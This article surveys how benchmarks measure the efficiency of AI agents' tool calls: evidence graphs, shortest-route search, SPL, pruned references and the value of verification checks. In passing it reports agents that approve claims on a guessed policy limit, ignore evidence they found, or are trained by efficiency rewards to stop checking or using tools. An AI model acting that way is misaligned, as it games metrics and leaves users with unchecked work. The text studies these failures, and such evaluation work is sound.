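| GPT-6.1 Sol | Combined them into four sheets | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 text-recognition calls, in two rounds | 50 | 9 |
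| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Text-recognition calls, in four rounds | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Text-recognition calls, in eight rounds | 85 | 58 |

Sol made the fewest calls and Terra needed the fewest rounds. Rounds may matter more for cost, because the model usually has to reprocess the growing record in each one. Across the benchmark, the number of rounds predicted every model's token use better than the number of calls did.

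An approach can have a higher EIR because it uses more calls, so EIR doesn't settle which approach is better. Suppose two agents each waste five calls on this task. One reads the receipts on four sheets, so 4 of its 9 calls are Effective, or 44%. The other reads them one at a time, so 32 of its 37 calls are Effective, or 86%. The second agent scores higher only because it spreads its useful work over more calls. Liu and colleagues therefore advise reading EIR together with the number of calls. That number can be compared with the number in the reference solution, which isn't a proven minimum because agents can beat it.

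### Are the uncredited calls really wasted?

Errors and exact repeats are easy to identify, but a call is labelled Redundant only because it matches nothing in the graph. Most of the differences between models depend on this label. On 102 tasks that both models solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls than MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Redundant calls account for 82.3% of that difference, and errors and repeats for only 7.7%. If the graphs lack useful steps, calls that carry out those steps will be wrongly labelled Redundant, which makes this label the least reliable part of the measure.

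Annotations are most likely to miss useful steps in strategy tasks, where an agent may have to test several ideas to find the right one. In one such task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to work out the structure of a mesh from an image. It built three complete candidate meshes, projected each one back onto the image, and measured its distance from the visible points. The best candidate was off by a median of 2 pixels and the other two by about 13, so the answer was clear. The work looks careful, but only 8 of the 35 calls were Effective. The other 27 may include waste, or attempts that helped the agent rule something out.

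All 27 models had a lower EIR on strategy tasks than on routine ones. They may have wasted more calls on the harder problems, or the graphs may cover a smaller share of the useful work there. The published results can't separate these explanations.

Agents that check the evidence a second time face the same problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extra calls may be justified when a receipt is hard to read or an apparent duplicate needs checking. Yet in the example of claim C04, the agent lost credit for confirming the receipt's text with another tool after viewing it. In another task, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro both got the right answer, but GPT-6 Astra encoded the problem, solved it and saved the result in one call, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro took eight calls and added several checks. Training agents to raise their EIR might teach them to stop checking their work, and failure to check was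 the clearest fault in AgentLens's Lucky Passes.

### Did the agent use what it found?

The program can also give credit for evidence that the agent ignored or misunderstood. In a spreadsheet task, Qwen3.8-Max ran a check that printed the location of an empty formula cell, then submitted the file without filling the cell. In three other failed runs, the agent found sound evidence but misidentified what it described. One agent, for instance, found the uphill direction of a slope and reported it as the downhill direction.

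The final check caught these mistakes because they led to wrong results. It would not catch an agent that opened the policy, ignored the limit, and approved a claim that happened to be payable. That run would match every node in the expense-claim graph and satisfy the additional rule.

An experiment can be a better test than a match of whether agents use the evidence. Lin and colleagues changed a field in the records for 22 of the single-action cases in SafeActBench so that the action was no longer allowed, but left the request unchanged. The three combinations of model and harness they tested then acted 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points less often, so the records must have influenced many of the decisions. But such an experiment requires a second version of the task and more runs, and it shows how an agent tends to behave, not whether it used the evidence in a particular run.

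### An audit without published results

Liu and colleagues describe how to test their call labels. Two reviewers would examine complete runs that had played no part in building or adjusting the graphs. They would decide which calls contributed to the task before seeing the program's labels, and settle their disagreements afterwards. Two error rates follow from this:

miss rate = useful calls not labelled Effective / all useful calls

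false-credit rate = useless calls labelled Effective / all useless calls

They would accept a miss rate of up to 10% but set no limit on the rate of false credit, and they report no results for either. The human review of the graphs shows that the listed claims are sound, but it doesn't show whether the program labels an unfamiliar run correctly.

Some of the reported differences are probably too large for missed calls to explain. Even if the program labelled all of GPT-6 Astra's calls correctly and gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro no false credit, it would have to miss 35% of Kimi's useful calls on strategy tasks to produce the whole gap between 52.4% and 33.9%. A miss rate that high for one model and zero for the other seems unlikely, although Kimi's testing and checking would expose it to more misses than a model that works in fewer, larger steps. Differences of a few points, such as the one between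 Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Kimi-K3, could easily come from labelling errors.

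## How do we know that the annotated minimum is minimal?

A reference solution shows one way to solve the task, but it doesn't rule out a solution with fewer calls. In the expense claim, the minimum is five calls if agents must open the files one at a time, but three if a script may read them all and two if guessing is allowed. If a script could also write to the database and send messages, one call would be enough. The minimum therefore depends on the available tools and the rules of the task, and a designer has to state both completely to prove it.

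### Searching every route

*DetourBench* does this for 25 tasks in areas such as software maintenance, medication reviews, banking and freight. Each task is a finite transition system, meaning it has a limited set of states and fixed rules for how each action changes the state. A state consists of the records the agent has opened, the credentials it has acquired, and whether the task is still active, solved or irreversibly wrong. Every action lists the records and credentials the agent must already have. Opening a record may reveal new actions, which the agent can then use at any time without retracing its steps.

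A program finds the minimum by breadth-first search. It works out every state the agent can reach with one call, then every state it can reach with two, and so on. The first successful route it finds is a shortest one, because the program has already ruled out everything shorter. The program then replays this route in the environment the agents use to confirm that the route works. The minimums for the 25 tasks range from 9 to 20 calls.

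The search is fast for tasks of this size. The largest took about a quarter of a second and required 13,541 states. But each state includes the set of records opened so far, and *n* records can form up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such sets, so the number of states could rise steeply for larger tasks. If an agent can browse the web or write arbitrary programs, listing all its possible actions is impractical.

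In this kind of environment, the designers make the evidence a prerequisite for the decision, so an expense-claim version would refuse to record a decision until the agent had opened all three files. This makes the annotated minimum correct, but it also changes the test. The agent in Run C would get an error message and might then read the policy, whereas an ordinary expenses database would accept its guess.

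### Are the required records really necessary?

The designers checked the prerequisites by deleting each of the 314 records and actions on the shortest routes, one at a time, and rerunning the search. In 309 cases, the agent could no longer reach the goal. The other five records or actions had substitutes, and in three of those cases the alternative route was just as short.

The audit's result is good evidence that the programs enforce the designers' rules, but weak evidence that the rules are right. If a designer had made the restaurant's menu a prerequisite for approving the dinner, the menu would have counted as indispensable in the audit too.

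For four tasks, the designers therefore also changed what the records said and checked whether the correct decision changed. One task concerns an importer who relied on a customs ruling that the authorities later revoked. The correct duty is 5.3%, but it becomes 20.0% if the goods entered the country on 1 June 1993 instead of 15 April. No decision can be reached if required evidence is removed, while replacing the twelve irrelevant records does not affect it. The same test would justify reading the policy in the expense claim, since a limit of €40 would turn the approval into a refusal. For the remaining 21 tasks, the only support for the claim that the evidence is necessary is the designers' own account of the scenario.

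### Attainment, remaining work and detour

Suppose the shortest successful route takes *L* calls and the agent has made *C* calls. The remaining work, *R*, is the smallest number of further calls that would lead to success from the state in which the agent stopped. The same search program calculates it. *DetourBench* then defines three measures:

attainment = *L* / *C*

progress = 1 − *R* / *L*

detour = (*C* + *R* − *L*) / *L*

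Attainment applies only to successful runs. Progress and detour also apply to unfinished runs, but not after an irreversible error, because further calls can no longer lead to success. The count *C* includes calls that fail or repeat earlier ones.

The table shows these measures for the expense claim, assuming that the environment rejects run C's decision and notification and that the agent then gives up.

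| Run | Calls made | Calls remaining | Attainment, *L* = 5 | Detour, *L* = 5 | Attainment, *L* = 3 | Detour, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the five listed calls) | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B (the same five, plus seven wasted) | 12 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| C (never reads the policy) | 4 | 3 | Undefined | 0.40 | Undefined | 1.33 |
| D (reads all three files with a script) | 3 | 0 | Not possible | Not possible | 1.00 | 0 |

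Allowing the script lowers run A's attainment from 1 to 0.6, although its agent did nothing differently. It also lowers run C's progress from 0.4 to 0, because run C's agent has read two of the three files but still needs three calls, as many as an agent that starts from nothing and uses the script.

The benchmark also limits each run to one and a half times the minimum, rounded up. With a minimum of five, this limit would stop run B after eight calls. Successful runs therefore can't have an attainment much below two thirds, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.89 is more significant than it would be if their attainment could fall close to zero.

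### The same success at different costs

Five models attempted each of the 25 tasks three times, which gave 375 runs, of which 276 succeeded.

| Model | Success rate | Attainment in successful runs | Invalid or repeated calls in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 | 4.0% |
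| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 | 3.4% |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often but took shorter routes than DeepSeek and Qwen when it did succeed. Its routes were also shorter than theirs on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the difference.

On eight tasks, every model succeeded every time, so a final-result check could not separate them. The gap in attainment between the best and worst model on these tasks ranged from 0.074 to 0.190. The widest gap was on a software policy check with a minimum of 15 calls, where Claude used 17.0 calls on average and GLM used 21.7. Neither made any invalid or repeated calls. GLM used the extra calls on unrelated software packages, rejected fixes and release information. A grader that checked only for errors and repeats would therefore have rated the two models equally.

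These eight tasks show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. For most of the benchmark, the designers kept only tasks on which the models differed in success or cost.

The remaining work also shows how close failed runs came to success. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 reached the call limit, and 47 of those were within two calls of success. On a freight-planning task, two failed runs gave up one call short of success, three ran out of calls, and one committed to the wrong plan, which the agent could not undo. A final-result check gives all six a zero. So many near misses suggest that the success rates depend heavily on the call limit, which the designers did not vary.

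### One missing sentence

A separate experiment changed only what the agent was told at the start. Each of 40 problems had two versions with the same records, actions, correct answer and minimum. One version included a sentence naming a "point-in-time view", presumably a page that shows rules as they stood on a given date. The other omitted the sentence, although the view was still available. Four models attempted each version three times, for 960 runs.

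| Model | Used the view, with sentence | Used the view, without | Succeeded, with sentence | Succeeded, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 100% | 5% | 98% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 2% | 85% | 42% |

On average, success fell by 41 percentage points, and agents read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run. Even when a model solved both versions of a problem, its attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637 on average. Removing the sentence did not make the models less capable, so attainment partly measures how much the task reveals about where to look.

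### Is it fair to compare an agent with a search that knows everything?

The minimum was the same for both versions because the search program has access to the whole task and doesn't need the hint. An agent has to open the records to find out what they contain. Suppose the receipt in the expense claim is one of ten photographs with uninformative file names. The search program opens the right one first and needs five calls in total. An agent that opens the photographs in random order until it finds the receipt needs 5.5 calls on average for that step alone. Its attainment would average about 0.58, even though no agent could do better with the same information.

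The prerequisites prevent *DetourBench*'s search program from skipping evidence, and every piece of annotated evidence lies on the shortest route. But *DetourBench* acknowledges that the program can always pick the right record first from among several that look alike. The paper doesn't correct for this advantage, and it describes detour as the excess over the best choice in hindsight, not as proof that any particular call was unreasonable. A correction would need a second reference limited to the information the agent has, which *DetourBench* doesn't include.

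An attainment of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that 11% of an agent's calls were wasted. The measure is fairer for comparing agents on the same task, since they all face the same disadvantage. Luck in choosing among similar records still affects single runs, though.

### Weaker ways to fix a minimum

Most benchmarks take their reference from a solution that worked. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, provide 1,780 scientific tools and 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Experts verified a sequence of tool calls for each task, and its length serves as the reference. The score is success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure that researchers proposed in 2018 for agents that navigate through physical spaces:

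SPL = (1 / *N*) × Σ *S*<sub>*i*</sub> × *L*<sub>*i*</sub> / max(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>, *L*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the agent solves task *i* and 0 otherwise, *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the reference path, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the agent's path. An agent that solves a task in twice as many steps as the reference scores 0.5 on it.

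In navigation, a program can calculate the shortest path from a map. Shen and colleagues have no such map, and they acknowledge that their reference is one valid strategy and not necessarily the best. They therefore interpret SPL as agreement with the reference strategy, but the formula compares only lengths, so an agent can get full marks by following a completely different route of the same length.

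The formula also hides evidence that a reference is too long. If an agent needs fewer steps than the reference, the maximum in the denominator caps its score at 1. With the annotator's five calls as the reference, run D would score 1, and so would run C, provided the grader checked only the final result. CORE's efficiency measure, by contrast, is undefined for such runs.

Because SPL combines success with path length, it can be hard to interpret. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the tasks and had an SPL of 0.24, while o3 solved 32.0% but had a higher SPL of 0.26. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path score on solved tasks, which is about 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.81 for o3. By the same calculation, Pixtral-12B scores at least 0.9, although it solved only 7.2% of the tasks. It probably solved mostly short ones, which have few opportunities for detours.

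A language model can also shorten a successful run. In *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model first solved each task, which combined images with online tools. A second model rejected runs with factual errors or steps in the wrong order. It then removed failed and redundant calls from the remaining runs and grouped calls that could run at the same time. People checked the scope and logic of the results, which the researchers call "optimal" trajectories. The benchmark has 211 of them, with 1,337 calls in total.

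Pruning can turn run B into run A but not into run D, because it only removes calls from a route that somebody has already found. At best, the result is irreducible. Grouping calls reduces the number of rounds but not the number of calls.

The choice of reference matters because Zhou and colleagues use it to measure precision and recall. GPT-5 had the highest recall, 0.627, but a precision of only 0.264. It made 14.8 calls per task, while the references average 6.3. Some of the unmatched calls were presumably retries, but others may belong to routes that the pruned solution doesn't contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much higher precision, 0.480, mainly because it made only 2.7 calls per task. Its recall was 0.193.

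*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can succeed with fewer calls than a pruned minimum. Ye and colleagues trained models to use fewer calls when answering research questions. For each training question, a language model reduced a successful run to a "minimal chain" of essential steps, whose length set the reference budget. Late in training, successful runs on questions with a budget of five used 2.9 to 3.5 calls on average, depending on the size of the model. The models may have found shorter routes or answered partly from memory, but either way, five was not the smallest number of calls that could produce a correct answer. The training method requires only a budget that an agent can achieve, not a true minimum. An error in the budget makes the incentive to save calls stronger or weaker, but an extra call never raises the reward if the result and the evidence stay the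 same.

Other benchmarks use a human solution as the baseline. *RideWay* (2026) counts how many more tool calls and conversation turns an agent uses to book rides than a human reference does. Such baselines, like the reference solutions of Liu and colleagues, are adequate for comparing agents, but the difference between an agent and the baseline is not an exact measure of waste.

### Would the agent have succeeded without the call?

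A tool call can look useful and still make no difference to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) studies two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, an agent is asked what a glove in a photograph of street food is made of. It writes code that only displays the photograph again, then answers correctly. A model without tools also answers correctly.

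The researchers compared each agent with the same agent instructed not to write code, and with a separate model trained on similar data without tool use. At least one of these alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. The Thyme figure is less informative about tool calls because Thyme seldom made any. The researchers analysed 804 of its runs with tool calls, compared with more than 28,000 for DeepEyesV2.

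When DeepEyesV2 used a tool, 9.3% of its answers were right where the tool-free version was wrong, and 9.4% were wrong where the tool-free version was right. A language model also checked whether the tool in each run had supplied new, correct information that the agent then used. Even on the problems where the tool appeared to have done so, the tool-free version solved 59.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme.

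Annotations that come only from reading successful runs are open to doubt, because a successful run can include calls the agent didn't need. An annotator who sees an agent enlarge part of an image and then answer correctly may well list the enlargement as required, even if the agent could have answered without it. Running the task without tools is an easy way to find such cases.

But the test shows only whether an agent needs the call to give the right answer, not whether it needs the call to justify that answer. An agent that could not open the policy might still correctly approve the €48 dinner because the answer is easy to guess, but it would need to read the policy to justify the approval. Changing the limit to €40, as in the customs example, better tests whether the decision depends on the policy.

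The results may also not extend far beyond image tasks. The two agents had the whole image before they made any call, so a tool could mostly help them see it better, whereas a tool that opens a policy document gives the agent new information. On the science tasks that Shen and colleagues used, GPT-5 solved 32.3% without tools and 41.3% with them. Even if it solved all the same tasks again with tools, more than a fifth of its successes with tools were on tasks it had failed without them.

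### Should checks count as waste?

A shortest route contains no steps that only re-check what the agent has already found. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) describes a run in which GPT-4.1 had already found the café name it needed but searched once more to be careful. GPT-4.1's efficiency score fell, while a model that skipped the search got full marks. Ye and colleagues also classify continuing to confirm a fact as redundant once the agent has enough information.

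A reasonable argument for counting such calls as waste is that each one lengthens the record the model reprocesses in every later round. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the same trained model answered a question with three calls when told to limit its calls and with seven when allowed to make more. The four extra calls were all checks, and both answers were correct. Across the whole test set, the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 39.8% to 43.8% when it was allowed extra calls, while that of a 27-billion-parameter model fell slightly, from 57.4% to 54.7%.

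Checks can also take time away from other work. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight agents that had to pass compulsory checks with eight that did not. All eight agents with compulsory checks recalculated their main results from saved data, while only one of the others did. But the agents without compulsory checks more often explored other ideas or tried to disprove their own claims. The study found no improvement in the validity of the conclusions, but it could hardly have detected one because 15 of the 16 agents reached the same main conclusion.

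The case for checks is stronger when tools make mistakes. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a program secretly altered the first relevant result an agent received, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but left the original table intact. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of 118 tasks in one attempt, and all of them when it started again from scratch and the second answer counted. Liu and colleagues would label an identical second call a Repeat, but here it could be the call that returned the correct figure. In *DetourBench*, opening the same record twice is always unnecessary, because the records never change and the tools never return false information.

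A check helps only if it brings in better evidence. Telling the agent to verify its first answer raised the success rate to only 90%, less than starting again did. In a smaller test, fresh attempts succeeded 48 times out of 48 when the new evidence was clean, but never when the program had altered the new evidence too. Two attempts took about twice as long as one. Tao and Yin conclude that evaluators should judge checks by the evidence they obtain, the errors they help correct and the resources they use, rather than by how often agents make them.

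This can be written as a simple condition. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's information is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals and corrects the error, *h* is the harm that the error would do, and *c* is the cost of the check. If a text-recognition tool misreads one receipt in a hundred, a second tool catches half of those errors, and a wrong payment costs €30 to put right, the check is worth up to €0.15. Running the same tool again might be worth nothing, because it could make the same mistake.

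Write actions often make *h* large. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tools that may report an error after carrying out the action. An agent that simply retried activated a customer more than once in 20% of runs when faults were mild and 72% when they were severe. Looking up whether the activation had already happened greatly reduced duplicates. A grader that penalized this lookup would encourage agents to skip it.

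Some graders already allow for useful extra calls. For a shopping assistant, *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) divides the number of matched calls by the sum of the number expected and a penalty for unjustified extras. Extra lookups are largely unpenalized, but every unjustified change to the shopping cart adds to the penalty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) goes further in a scoring guide for coding agents. It counts low-value calls as inefficiency, but also counts failing to verify work, since the user then has to verify it.

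The choice matters more in training. In a study by Ye and colleagues, a language model judged that about a fifth of the calls their 9-billion-parameter model learned to leave out had been necessary. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method that rewards correct answers with fewer calls. After 300 training steps, it had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt.

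An annotator can avoid some of this by marking certain checks as optional, meaning neither required nor counted as waste. For the expense claim, a second reading of the receipt with a different tool could be optional, because it might catch a mistake before the payment goes out. Run B's repeated reads of unchanged files would still count as waste. The same distinction applies to questions for the user. In one *RideWay* run, the user had twice told the agent to handle an airport pickup itself, and the agent asked for the same address three more times.

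## Why are open-ended tasks so hard to annotate?

The expense claim involves only three files, one rule and one right decision, so an annotator can mark a second reading of the receipt as optional. Suppose the finance manager instead asks an agent to find out whether €60 is still a reasonable limit for client dinners, and to recommend a new one if it isn't.

A task is open-ended if it has no single correct end state, no fixed set of sources, or a standard of success that requires judgment. The manager's request is open in all three ways. One good report might recommend €70 everywhere, and another might recommend separate limits for Paris and Lisbon. The agent could consult menus, inflation figures, past claims or other companies' policies, and readers may disagree about whether its case is convincing. Many tasks are open in only one way, such as a question about an obscure historical fact,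 which can have one correct answer that appears on dozens of websites.

### Where a list of evidence breaks down

Nobody can list all the routes to a good answer in advance. If ten sources bear on the dinner limit and any three are enough for a sound recommendation, there are 120 possible sets of three, and an agent can read each set in six orders. Real agents also take very different routes. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) graphed how several agents searched the web to answer the same 150 questions. Three of the agents had graphs with medians of 21, 67 and 103 nodes, most of them search queries, yet they answered fairly similar shares of the questions correctly (45%, 49% and 39%).

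The same fact can also appear in several documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a set of hard web-research questions with labelled supporting documents. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) points out that the answers in *BrowseComp-Plus* typically appear in two documents and sometimes in as many as ten, and that any one of these documents is enough. A grader that required all of them would fail agents that stopped after finding the answer in one.

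Labels can miss valid sources too. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines cases where a search system for chatbots seemed to have found no evidence, but a judge found the answer in the search results. For one strong system, the answer was in a document included in the dataset as a distractor for the same question in 41% of these cases, and in a near-copy of a labelled document in 14%. The judge was also imperfect, accepting 8% of the passages that human annotators had rejected on another dataset.

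General-purpose tools make annotation difficult even when the documents are fixed. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with terminal commands instead of a search engine. Like run D's script, one command can scan many files and print only the matching lines. A list of required search calls would be useless here. A list of required documents would work better, but the annotator would still have to decide whether seeing one line of a page counts as reading it.

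Some sources change after the annotator has finished. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live online services. It describes its results as a snapshot from May 2026 and warns that a few tasks may become impossible or trivially easy as the services change.

Finally, experts disagree about what good work requires. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts preferred the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed more often about law than about the arts. These experts judged whole reports, not lists of evidence, but they would probably disagree about lists too, because an annotator who prefers reports with regional prices is likely to mark regional prices as required.

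### Labelling the run instead of the task

An annotator who waits until the run is over doesn't have to predict the agent's route, only to judge it. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, in which five models each attempted 200 tasks. The tasks came equally from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; GAIA, which requires broader web research; BFCL; and τ²-Bench, which tests customer service under a written policy. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool call, and gets one of three labels:

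- **+1:** the step is correct and advances the task.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing anything that matters.

After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

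On the expense claim, run D's script would get +1 even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. Run C's decision would probably get −1 because the agent made up the limit, and its notification would also get −1 because it depends on that decision. In run B, the repeated reads would probably get 0, and the repeated attempts to open the same mistyped file name would get −1.

Two experts labelled each run independently and gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most steps in successful runs are correct and two careless annotators who usually answered "+1" would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

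κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, so their annotators achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. This kappa implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of only 0.43.

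Fan and colleagues gave these annotators official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because in pilot studies they were less consistent on GAIA and τ²-Bench, where it was often unclear how to label a step. Both annotators could have followed the same bad suggestion, although the final labels matched the models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. A separate group later relabelled 100 runs without the models' suggestions and agreed with the final labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, but it suggests that unaided annotators would agree somewhat less than 89.1% of the time.

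The labels also reveal faults in runs that ended well. In successful runs, between 3.8% (BFCL) and 14.0% (HotpotQA) of the steps were wrong.

### Can a model find the first error?

Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label the same steps. The first error matters most, because the labels of later steps often depend on it. A model gets credit for a run if it marks the same first error as the humans, or if neither marks any error.

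| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error: HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (thinking) | 81.6% | 70.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (thinking) | 75.9% | 68.4% | 58.0% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (thinking, 2507) | 68.5% | 64.8% | 46.4% | 35.2% | 61.6% | 52.0% |
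| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 59.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 38.0% | 38.9% |

Even the best model misjudged the first error in about a third of the runs, though newer models may do better. All five models did worse on GAIA than on HotpotQA, which fits the idea that open research is harder to judge. But they also did worse on BFCL than on HotpotQA, even though BFCL tasks have definite end states. BFCL runs average about ten steps and HotpotQA runs only three to five, so length probably matters as well as openness.

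Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and models often marked them as correct. The usefulness of a search may depend on what the agent does with the result several steps later.

Experts also have to label new runs each time a model is added. Adding a sixth model to this benchmark would require two experts to label about 1,700 more steps each, if its runs were of average length.

### Longer runs, less agreement

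The runs in AgentProcessBench average fewer than nine steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Twenty-two graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. It later checked its budget and corrected a different mistake, but not this one.

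In the 294 runs where the researchers could compare two or more annotators' answers, pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The 40.3% isn't directly comparable with the 89.1% in AgentProcessBench, because it is harder to agree on one step out of 156 than on one label out of three. But annotators who are more than 20 steps apart are probably blaming different events. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers excluded 60 of the 1,200 reviewed runs because the labels were ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported.

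*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls this kind of labelling "inherently ambiguous" and keeps only the 86 runs on which at least two of three annotators agreed. This gives cleaner labels, but an automatic grader's accuracy on these runs is weak evidence of how it would do on runs where no two experts agreed.

Long runs don't always produce such disagreement. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people annotated each of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. Error messages and test results may make it easier to see what went wrong in a coding run. However, both people were reviewing annotations drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft. The researchers used drafts because labelling more than 63,000 steps by hand would have cost too much.

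### Making the task easier to annotate

A designer can also restrict the tasks until experts can agree on what a correct answer contains. Bandi and colleagues did this for MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools from 36 services. The agents reach these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to external tools. The experts who wrote the tasks had to follow several rules:

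- The agent needs external data to answer.
- The information stays valid throughout the testing period.
- The request is unambiguous and contains no subjective language.
- The request sounds natural and doesn't reveal which tools to use.

For each task, the expert also chose a set of tools that supply the "minimum necessary evidence" and added plausible distractors. On average, an agent gets about 15 tools and needs four of them. The expert recorded a reference sequence, averaging 9.8 calls, and ran it to confirm that the task can be solved.

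The expert lists the factual claims that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average. A language model gives each claim 1 if the agent's answer fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. The reference calls don't affect this score, so agents may take any route. The calls are used only to diagnose failures, such as stopping before gathering all the evidence. Bandi and colleagues caution that even these diagnoses may favour the expert's own route.

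Whether run C would pass depends on which claims the expert lists. If the only claims were that the agent approved the dinner and notified the employee, run C would pass. If the expert also required the answer to state the €60 limit, an agent that left it out would score 2/3 and fail.

A task can still be ambiguous under these rules. In one published example, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, and the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate". Three campaigns tie at 15%, and the claims require the agent to report the tie and give the dates and localities of all three. An agent that took the request literally and reported one campaign might get full marks for the paper's title and abstract, half marks each for the date and locality, and nothing for the tie, so it would fail with a score of 3/5.

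The tasks took experts an average of 4.6 hours each, or about 4,600 hours in total. The restrictions also change what the agent has to do. To fit the finance manager's question into this format, an expert might ask which of last year's dinners in Lisbon exceeded the limit, and by how much on average. This version has one answer and stable data, but the expert has already decided that past claims are the relevant evidence and that menus and inflation are not. That decision was arguably the hardest part of the original task, and the agent no longer has to make it.

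The rules that make a task possible to annotate therefore also make it less open. A high score on MCP-Atlas is good evidence that an agent can find facts in unfamiliar services and combine them, but weaker evidence that it can work out what a vague request calls for. The strategy tasks in TAE-Bench leave more of that interpretation to the agent, but their evidence graphs required three expert solutions per task.

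### Labelled documents for web research

Web research is a middle case, because a question can have one short answer but almost unlimited possible sources. BrowseComp-Plus builds on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 such questions with answers but no supporting pages. Chen and colleagues added the evidence by working backwards from the answers.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer, and asked it to find web pages that support each clue in the question. It returned no usable evidence for 124 questions.
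2. They downloaded the pages and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was unavailable or didn't exist.
3. Annotators marked the passages that justify each clue, and checked that all the evidence together answers the whole question. If it didn't, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.
4. They also marked "gold" documents, which contain the answer itself, even if only implicitly. If the answer is that a researcher has seven publications, a page that lists all seven counts.

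Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours on this, or about 24 minutes per question, and agreed more than 80% of the time when they checked samples of one another's work. They approved 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. About a third of the original questions are therefore missing, and these may well include many whose evidence is hardest to find.

Chen and colleagues then fixed the collection of documents so that the evidence can't change or disappear. Agents search 100,195 saved documents, including many that look relevant but don't help. An agent's recall is the share of the labelled evidence documents that its searches returned. With the same search tool, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 answered similar shares of the questions correctly (35.4% and 36.1%), but GPT-4.1's recall was 36.9% and Opus 4's was 50.8%. Opus 4 was apparently better at finding evidence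 but made less use of it.

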